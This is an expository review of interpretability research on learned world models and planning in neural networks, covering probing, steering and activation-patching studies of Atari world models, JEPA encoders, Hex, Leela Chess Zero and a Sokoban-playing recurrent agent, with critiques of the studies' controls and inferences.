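A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Suppose a network receives two successive frames of the white ball, which is at column 30.5 in the first and 32.5 in the second. A linear probe can compute the ball's speed, 2 columns per frame, by subtracting a weighted sum of the first frame's pixels from a weighted sum of the second's. Finding the speed in the network's activations is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. The paper generalizes this using a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. For a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state.

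A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output either. This condition excludes, for example, the position of a sofa in a network trained to report it, since the network's activations must contain that position at some point.

The third condition is that the model is *causal*, meaning that some aspect of the network's output depends on it in a predictable way. A floor plan that only appears on the owner's phone doesn't meet this condition. The paper's example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held this neuron at 0 and positive ones when they held it at 1. The neuron controls the tone but doesn't determine the next character, so the model is incomplete.

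These conditions don't include accuracy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict the board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The game has fewer than a million possible sequences, so the table would fit on a phone. They think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The distinction between a table and a model matters once the board gets larger, because the table has no entries for the larger board, though someone who cares only about predictions within the original game might disagree with them.

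The definition covers only the current state of the world. It does not require the network to represent what an action would do.

### The ball and the paddle in Breakout

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two world models trained to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, called tokens, and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and fitted linear probes to every layer. The table gives the R² for Breakout at each model's best layer.

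| Probe applied to | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Both models encode the paddle almost perfectly, but so do the raw pixels, so the paddle fails the "learned" condition. The other two baselines would not have revealed this. A score of 0.9994 is far above the untrained model's −1.14 because the untrained model scrambles information that was already clear in the image.

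The ball's horizontal position passes the test, since the probe fails on raw pixels but reaches an R² of 0.85 in IRIS. The probe's predictions are good but not precise. If the ball spent equal time in each of the frame's 64 columns, this R² would mean a typical error of about 7 columns.

These results may overstate how much IRIS has learned, for two reasons. First, an R² of −1.31 shows only that this probe failed, while the condition requires that no linear function would succeed. A colour frame of this size contains 12,288 numbers and each probe was trained on 8,000 frames, so the probe could easily overfit. A probe on the pixels might do better with more frames or a stronger penalty on large weights. Second, the component that compresses the frames already reaches 0.83, and the transformer adds only 0.02. If we treat the compressed frame as the transformer's input, the transformer has learned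 almost nothing about where the ball is. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly learns how things change over time, which probes on single frames would miss.

The ball's position is also hard to call emergent. Both models learn by predicting future frames, and the ball is in those frames.

Probes that used small neural networks raised the figure for the ball to 0.91 in both models. Zhang calls the difference between this and the linear result a "selectivity gap", but it measures how much of the encoding is nonlinear. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, and the study has no control task like theirs. The results for Pong were similar but higher, with linear probes reaching 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

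### Pushing the activations

A probe also provides a way to test the causal condition. Its weights w₁ to w_d define a direction in the space of activations, along which the predicted position increases fastest. The researcher can scale this direction to length 1, call it ŵ, and push the activations along it while the network is running:

h′ = h + αŵ

The later layers then run on h′ instead of h. If they use this encoding of the ball's position, shifting the encoded position to the right should make the model predict a ball further to the right.

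Zhang shifted the activations in the fifth layer of IRIS and measured the change in its token predictions with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses its representations of the ball and paddle.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because we should expect a correlation of about 0.97 from almost any direction. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, as long as the direction affects the output at all. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. KL divergence also doesn't measure which way the prediction changed, so the ball could have moved left, or the bricks could have changed colour. At the same push size, the effect was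 about 16 times as large for the paddle as for the ball (0.033 against 0.002), but the study doesn't report the effect of pushing the activations in a random direction, so we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than a random push would produce.

Research on steering language models, which uses the same kind of push, illustrates suitable controls. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), even a push in a random direction shifted the measured behaviour, by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, a push along the probe's direction shifted the behaviour by 23.7 points one way, and reversing the push shifted it by 17.8 points the other way, both relative to the random direction. The reversal matters because a push that merely disrupts the network would not be expected to have the opposite effect when reversed.

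A random direction may also be too weak a comparison. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and most random directions lie largely outside those high-variance ones. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two harder comparisons. One picks directions at random from the eight along which activations vary most. The other rebuilds the original direction from the same pairs of examples, but randomly flips which member of each pair counts as positive. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matched its control pushes by how much they disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts. The real directions changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all the controls stayed near zero.

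World models need a further check because each prediction feeds into later ones. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that a single push start the intended trajectory, and that the result differ from what happens with no push, a random push or a push aimed at the wrong target. In Breakout, this would mean moving the imagined ball to the right once and checking that it then bounces off the right-hand wall while the paddle stays where it was.

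### The ball that went missing

IRIS and DIAMOND have to predict frames or compressed frames, so their training encourages them to encode anything visible. Training encourages this less in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), because the model never has to reproduce a frame. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a predictor uses this vector and an action to predict the next latent vector. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same vector. *LeWorldModel* (2026) prevents this with an extra training term that spreads the vectors out, and reports that probes can recover physical quantities from them.

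Spreading out the latent vectors does not determine what information they encode. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounces on its own, and a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. After training, Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of frames to measure how the distance between latent vectors correlated with the distance between a ball's positions. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball.

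With plans of four steps, the planner succeeded in only 1.1% of trials. It simulates many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose final latent vector is closest to the goal's, so the distances between latent vectors need to reflect where the red ball is. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network during training to recover the positions of both balls from the latent vector. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43 and the success rate to 92.4%.

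Zhu and colleagues call the original encoder "lazy" because it captured only what it needed to reduce its prediction error. However, they measured distances instead of training a probe, so some information about the red ball may have survived in a form that hardly affects the distances. In Reacher, another of their tasks, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The correlation for LeWorldModel there was only 0.01, yet planning succeeded 84.8% of the time. A correlation near zero is therefore not enough to show that the information is missing. The two-ball result is convincing mainly because planning also failed and restoring the information fixed it.

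Trained probes can mislead in the opposite direction. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of this kind on Reacher. The table shows how well the probes' estimates of the arm's fingertip position correlated with its true position, and how often planning succeeded.

| Model | Linear probe | Small-network probe | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 64.3% |
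| LeWorldModel | 0.869 | 0.969 | 79.9% |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.777 | 0.972 | 81.3% |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.632 | 0.995 | 81.0% |

The fingertip's position was easiest to read from the model that planned worst, and the two best planners had the lowest linear probe scores. Ranking models by their probe scores can therefore put worse planners above better ones, though four models on one task can't establish a general rule.

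One possible reason is that planning also depends on predicting what actions will do. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this by adding noise to the predictions of a perfect simulator of a pole balancing on a cart. The planner's reward fell, even though probes still read the current state with an R² of 1. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar result in three trained copies of LeWorldModel that simulated a running robot. The current value of the task variable could be read from the models with an R² of about 0.6, but when they predicted how different actions would change the robot's speed over five steps, they did worse than a model that predicted no effect.

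### Properties that nobody has named

A probe can detect only properties that the experimenter thinks to look for, and systems that play better than people may represent many properties that players have no word for.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports on probing a transformer that plays at grandmaster level for human concepts such as control of the centre. The probes' accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien". The probe results don't show whether the deeper layers contain unfamiliar concepts, familiar ones in a nonlinear form, or mostly information about which move to play.

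Researchers can also look for structure in the activations first and interpret it later. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted the internal vectors of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight groups without using labels. The groups were related to physical differences between the videos, such as how a hand grasps an object. This relationship was clearly not due to chance, but it was small, at 1.2% to 3.9% of the information that eight groups could carry. A more common approach is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies sparse methods of this kind to a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Researchers must still use human vocabulary to name each direction, based on the positions that activate it.

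Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines from the same position. They then looked for a direction along which the activations scored consistently higher in the chosen line, favouring directions that used few of the network's units. Many such directions exist, so they kept only those that were teachable and novel. They tested whether a direction was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that scored highly along it, then checking whether the weaker version chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They tested whether a direction was novel by checking whether it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from human games.

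Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen in this way, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and did better on new ones afterwards. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Even so, the teaching test with the weaker network suggests that the positions share something a learner can pick up and apply elsewhere, even if nobody can put it into words. A probe for a named concept could not have found it, because nobody would have known how to label the positions.

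## Information that guides action

A Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle may encode the ball's position without using it. Encoded information is action-guiding content only if the agent's choice of action depends on it in a way that fits what it represents. If the information represents the ball's position, the agent should move its paddle to where its internal state places the ball.

The definition combines three claims:

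1. The information is present. A probe can read the ball's height from the activations.
2. Changing the information changes the action. If a researcher scrambles the activations that carry the ball's height, the paddle moves differently.
3. The action changes in the way the content would lead one to expect. If the researcher sets those activations to the values they usually take for a high ball, the paddle goes up, even though the ball on the screen is low.

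Even a random push can change what a network does, so a changed action alone is only weak evidence about what the activations represent.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed similar criteria in 2023 for research on language models. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them, activations represent a property if they correlate with it, the model uses this information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. A researcher who makes the paddle chase a high ball that isn't there has deliberately caused a misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for dropping the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, but according to the paper, neither explains anything on its own.

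### Acting and acting for reasons

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that in genuine action a thought causes behaviour because of its content, and he explained this through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. Pecking at those moments brings tasty food, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state came to cause pecking partly because it occurs when red pellets are in view.

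Training can do the same for a network. If a ball-tracking signal comes to control the paddle, it probably does so because it tracked the ball during training and using it raised the score.

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them because training links the activations that correlate with pandas to the label "panda". But AlexNet pursues no goal, and its labels don't affect which image comes next. Butlin therefore requires that an agent's learning be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the agent learns to produce outputs because of their consequences over a whole episode.

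Model-free and model-based agents can both meet this requirement for minimal agency. Q-learning, a model-free method, passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led up to it. R-Max, a model-based algorithm, learns tables of where each action leads and what reward each state brings, then uses them to calculate several steps ahead. Minimal agency therefore requires little of an agent's internal state, and even a table of Q-values could be enough.

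On Butlin's account, agency requires the right training history. Suppose engineers use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer, to make a network copy a reinforcement learner's every move. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even though it behaves exactly as the reinforcement learner does.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also describes a more demanding form of agency. Systems that use a model of the environment to search forward can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can have intent too, although our everyday idea of intent suggests planning and a causal model of the world. A network trained without a model may still have learned to look ahead, so the label "model-free" doesn't rule out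 planning.

### Whether control needs representation

Some philosophers deny that controlling an action requires representation. The radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin give the example of chasing and grasping a swirling leaf. They hold that this act is directed at the leaf but does not represent it, and they would explain it through the re-enactment of earlier responses. On this view, a researcher might read the leaf's position from activity in a person's nervous system, and even alter the grasp by changing that activity, without having found a representation, because the activity would be just one cause of the grasp among others.

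Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reply in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that re-enactment may be enough for a fly, which has few actions to choose from. A person has to combine sight and touch, coordinate eyes and limbs, and sometimes do something nobody has tried before. Reinforcement learning explains how a system could manage this using two kinds of internal state. Value estimates stand for the reward the agent can expect, and forward models stand for the states its actions would lead to, so neither describes how things are now. Rusanen and colleagues think the enactivists are thinking of an older idea of representation, based on cells in a frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving dots.

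This reply works better for forward models than for values. An enactivist could describe a stored value as a trace of past rewards that makes an action more likely, without mentioning content. The enactivist would find it harder to explain in this way how an agent evaluates an action it has never tried.

The reply also does not settle whether an agent represents leaves. Rusanen and colleagues write that a forward model represents the algorithm's own formally specified environment, which may correspond only loosely to the physical world. This complication does not arise in board games, because the position on the board is the whole environment.

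### Nine patterns in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal grid, and the first to connect their own two edges with a chain of pieces wins. Players learn to recognise useful patterns such as the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

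In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero agent encoded and used nine such patterns on a 9×9 board. They examined 21 checkpoints, or copies of the agent saved during training. For each pattern, they trained linear probes on 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. They reported selectivity relative to a control that used the same boards with the cells consistently shuffled, which made the patterns meaningless in Hex.

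Lovering and colleagues also ran 100 behavioural tests per pattern, each putting the agent in a situation where it would act differently if it used a particular concept than if it ignored it. For a bridge, they connected the agent's two pieces to its edges of the board and gave the opponent a nearly finished chain. The opponent then filled one of the two cells between those pieces, and the agent had to fill the other or lose the game. For "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, the agent passed the test if it left them empty.

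By the end of training, probes could detect the patterns, and the agent could use all the helpful ones to win. But it still wasted moves on dead cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues point out that the agent isn't penalized for a wasted move if it doesn't change who wins, so training did little to discourage such moves.

With tree search, the agent began to pass the behavioural tests before its policy network could pass them alone. Passing rates also began to improve before probe accuracy did. This is probably because search can find the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves, even if the network doesn't recognise bridges. The network trains on the results of the search, so it later learns to encode the pattern itself. An agent can therefore use a pattern before its network clearly encodes it, so a behavioural test of the whole agent can't show that the network's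 internal state guided the move.

The probes and behavioural tests show that the final agent encodes the patterns and plays as if it uses them, but not that it plays that way because of what it encodes. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, so they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern on a board leads to failing to use it there. They add that an agent could treat all the tests of helpful patterns as the single task of interrupting an opponent who is about to win.

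### Activation patching

To find out whether a network relies on a piece of information, researchers can replace it while the network is running. This technique is called activation patching, and it works as follows for a chess position:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the best move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece missing, and save the activations.
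3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
4. Let the later layers finish, and check how far the probability of the best move has fallen.

A large fall means that the replaced activations contained information the network needed about the original position. Researchers often measure the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.5, for instance, lowers the probability from 50% to 18%.

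Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used patching on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses search, but they removed it and studied a single pass of the network. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. It calculates a move's final score from the vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers hypothesized that information about future moves might also be stored in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

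In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, because they count each player's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move, which it would store on h4.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each altered position had to change Leela's top move but have little effect on the weaker network, so that patching would isolate what Leela computed and the weaker network did not.

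### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

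Jenner and colleagues also found a likely route for the information. Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set the single number that controls this transfer to zero, leaving the other roughly 1.5 million attention values unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5.

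Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares that are a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads that matched the moving piece. This should stop the network from working out what the piece would do from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

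Finally, a simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The probe had an advantage because it was given the landing square of the first move and because the sample contained only puzzles that Leela solved.

Together these results support the first two claims, that the information is present and that changing it affects the output, and give some support to the third. The knight sacrifice is worth making only because of the rook move, so removing information about the rook move should make the sacrifice less likely, and it does. The evidence for the third claim would be stronger if changing the information led the network to choose a particular different move.

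*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to this. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network chooses a first move partly by what it leads to. Jenner and colleagues had looked at only one line per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

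Cruz also studied longer lines and found that patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move better than probes on an untrained network did, but their accuracy was low. The probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. The network may use that information indirectly, but so far there is evidence only that it is present.

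The mechanism is less general than the word "look-ahead" suggests. The layer 12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, particularly if checkmate follows. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. Cruz concludes that the results don't show whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned to associate certain arrangements of pieces with a pair of moves, without working out the position in between.

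Engineers trained this network by supervised learning on the search results of an earlier network, so by Butlin's standard it may not even be a minimal agent. But its look-ahead resembles the forward search that Butlin connects with acting for reasons. Whether content guides a network's output is therefore a different question from whether the network is an agent.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

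Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles that the same network gets wrong even though the right answer appears partway through its layers.

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. To see the move preferences after layer 5, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses moves. This gives a complete set of move probabilities for each layer. They then had these partial networks play one another. The table shows some of the networks' Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength.

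| Network read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Later layers greatly improve the network's play overall, but in some puzzles they replace a winning move with a worse one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network could follow the winning line after being given the winning first move, meaning that it gave each of its own later moves in that line a probability above 50%.

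In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The winning moves are mostly checks and captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Like AlphaZero, Leela also outputs a value for each position. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this value is higher after the winning move than after the move the network chooses.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there and an earlier layer found the winning move through a crude rule, such as preferring checks. They got similar results to the original experiments. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single number in the layer 12 head again lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. In one puzzle, the move's probability fell from 5.8%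 to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, though probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These results make a general failure of look-ahead unlikely, but they don't show that look-ahead found the winning move in every puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues also examined puzzles where patching revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing that number removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the network may have used other routes, or the move may not have depended on look-ahead.

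In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, so it can only lose first place in the small network that follows in the final layer.

### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish for properties such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated the expected change in a score c:

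Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a quiet move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to a sacrifice that lowers it by 20. The expected change in king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, so the layer slightly favours safety. Early and middle layers of Leela favoured attacking moves, while later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

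They then steered the network against this preference. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the activations that most increased the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. They shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half their average size. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, a far larger gain than shifts in random directions produced.

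This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but steering does more than restore suppressed answers. In the separate set, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must sometimes help the network find new answers. With steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, so a push towards aggression should improve the results even if nothing had been suppressed. But steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, nearly twice the rate for the never-solved ones, which suggests that it works better when the network has already found the move.

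A mistake by a newer Leela network fits this account. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position in which the network assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a queen move that gives immediate checkmate, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. The researchers removed individual features and measured how the move probabilities changed. They traced the mistake to too much weight on defensive considerations around one pawn.

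The preference for safety in Leela's policy network probably comes from ordinary games, where sacrifices usually lose. The training objective does not explain it. The network learns to match how often the search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it.

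### From causal effects to choices

Forgotten puzzles show that a representation can have causal effects without determining what a network does. In these positions, a probe can read the follow-up move, and removing information about it makes the winning move less likely, but the network doesn't play the winning move with or without that information. For example, zeroing one number lowers that move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This is a large change in log odds, but another move was already more likely.

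To infer that a representation guides action, we also need to know that nothing later in the network outweighs it. Researchers can check this by counting how often an intervention changes the move the network plays, including in positions where it plays badly. Jenner and colleagues had a good reason to leave those positions out, since they needed to know which line of moves the network might be representing. But a sample of only well-played positions can't show how often a correct representation is outweighed.

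Look-ahead in Leela probably guides the choice of move in many of the puzzles that the network solves, but it is outweighed in the forgotten ones. The same content can therefore guide action in one position and not in another.

Forgotten puzzles also weaken the opposite inference, from a bad move to a missing representation, because the network represents the right continuation and still fails. This supports the point in *Representation in large language models* that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. It also illustrates Quilty-Dunn's argument that a thinker can have a concept and be unable to use it because of the processing around it.

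The answer also depends on which system we count as the agent. With enough search, the full Leela engine plays the winning move in forgotten puzzles. It would need less search if it took its move preferences from layer 13, because the final layer directs the search towards safer moves first.

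## Plans inside a box-pushing agent

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so its training data contained look-ahead it could copy. Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban learn by model-free reinforcement learning, which gives them no look-ahead to copy, yet some appear to plan routes of dozens of moves before they act. Researchers have traced the plans inside these agents and much of the computation that produces them.

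### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around an 8×8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box moves it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step.

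*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

A DRC agent's memory has the same shape as the board. This agent has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of those 32 numbers taken across all the squares. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers in the 3×3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each update also uses a coarse summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

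Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests planning but might have another explanation. Bush and colleagues therefore say that an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires a separate world model, which would rule out model-free agents by definition.

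### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and looked for two feature concepts. A square's *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Its *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then one square up, onto a target. The box's starting square and the next one are labelled "right", the corner square is labelled "up", and the target is labelled "never" if the box stays there. Across the whole board, the labels form arrows that trace each box's route. The researchers can assign these labels only after the agent has finished the level, by looking back at what it did.

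The probe for a square takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. It computes a score for each class k as a weighted sum, w_k · g, where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of 32 weights. With five classes, the probe has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters. A probe this small, without the numbers for neighbouring squares, could hardly compute a route by itself.

Most squares belong to the class "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of the class's members that it finds. The table gives the average F1 score over the five classes. A perfect score is 1.

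| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A 3×3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| A 3×3 patch of layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A wider view helps the probe on the raw board much more than the probe on the agent's memory, which suggests that the agent stores each arrow at the square it belongs to. But the raw board is a weak baseline, because the agent's numbers for a square, unlike the raw square, can carry information from the whole board. The comparison shows that the network has brought information about the route together at the right place, but not that the route would be hard to predict from the full board.

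Bush and colleagues used the same method to test whether the agent stores its plan as a list of its next ten moves. The probes took a layer's entire memory as input and had 10,240 parameters, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan by location on the board instead of by time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of the agent's box moves 50 steps before they happened.

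### Redrawing the arrows

The probe's weights also provide a way to change the plan. Adding the vector w_k to a square's numbers raises the score of class k by the squared length of w_k:

w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + |w_k|²

If the squared length is 4, for example, the score rises by 4. The probe's odds for class k over a class whose vector is perpendicular to w_k then increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

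Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were the agent's own paths to the boxes in one set of levels and paths for a single box in the other. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, giving 200 levels per type. They then added the "never" vector to squares along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

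| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points for the agent's path. One likely reason for their success is that the levels offer only two routes, so anything that makes the short one less likely favours the long one. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there, while the result for boxes in layer 1 is much weaker.

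These experiments go further than the patching experiments on chess look-ahead, which mostly made a good move less likely. Here the researchers inserted a particular alternative plan, and the agent carried it out over a whole episode. In the examples they show, the other arrows also changed to fit the new route.

Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans to improve them. Without these edits, the agent failed another 200 levels because it always started by pushing a box onto the nearest target, which blocked a corridor it needed to enter. Adding a single arrow to its plan, for either stepping into the corridor or pushing the box aside, enabled it to solve levels it had failed, although success depended on which layer they changed.

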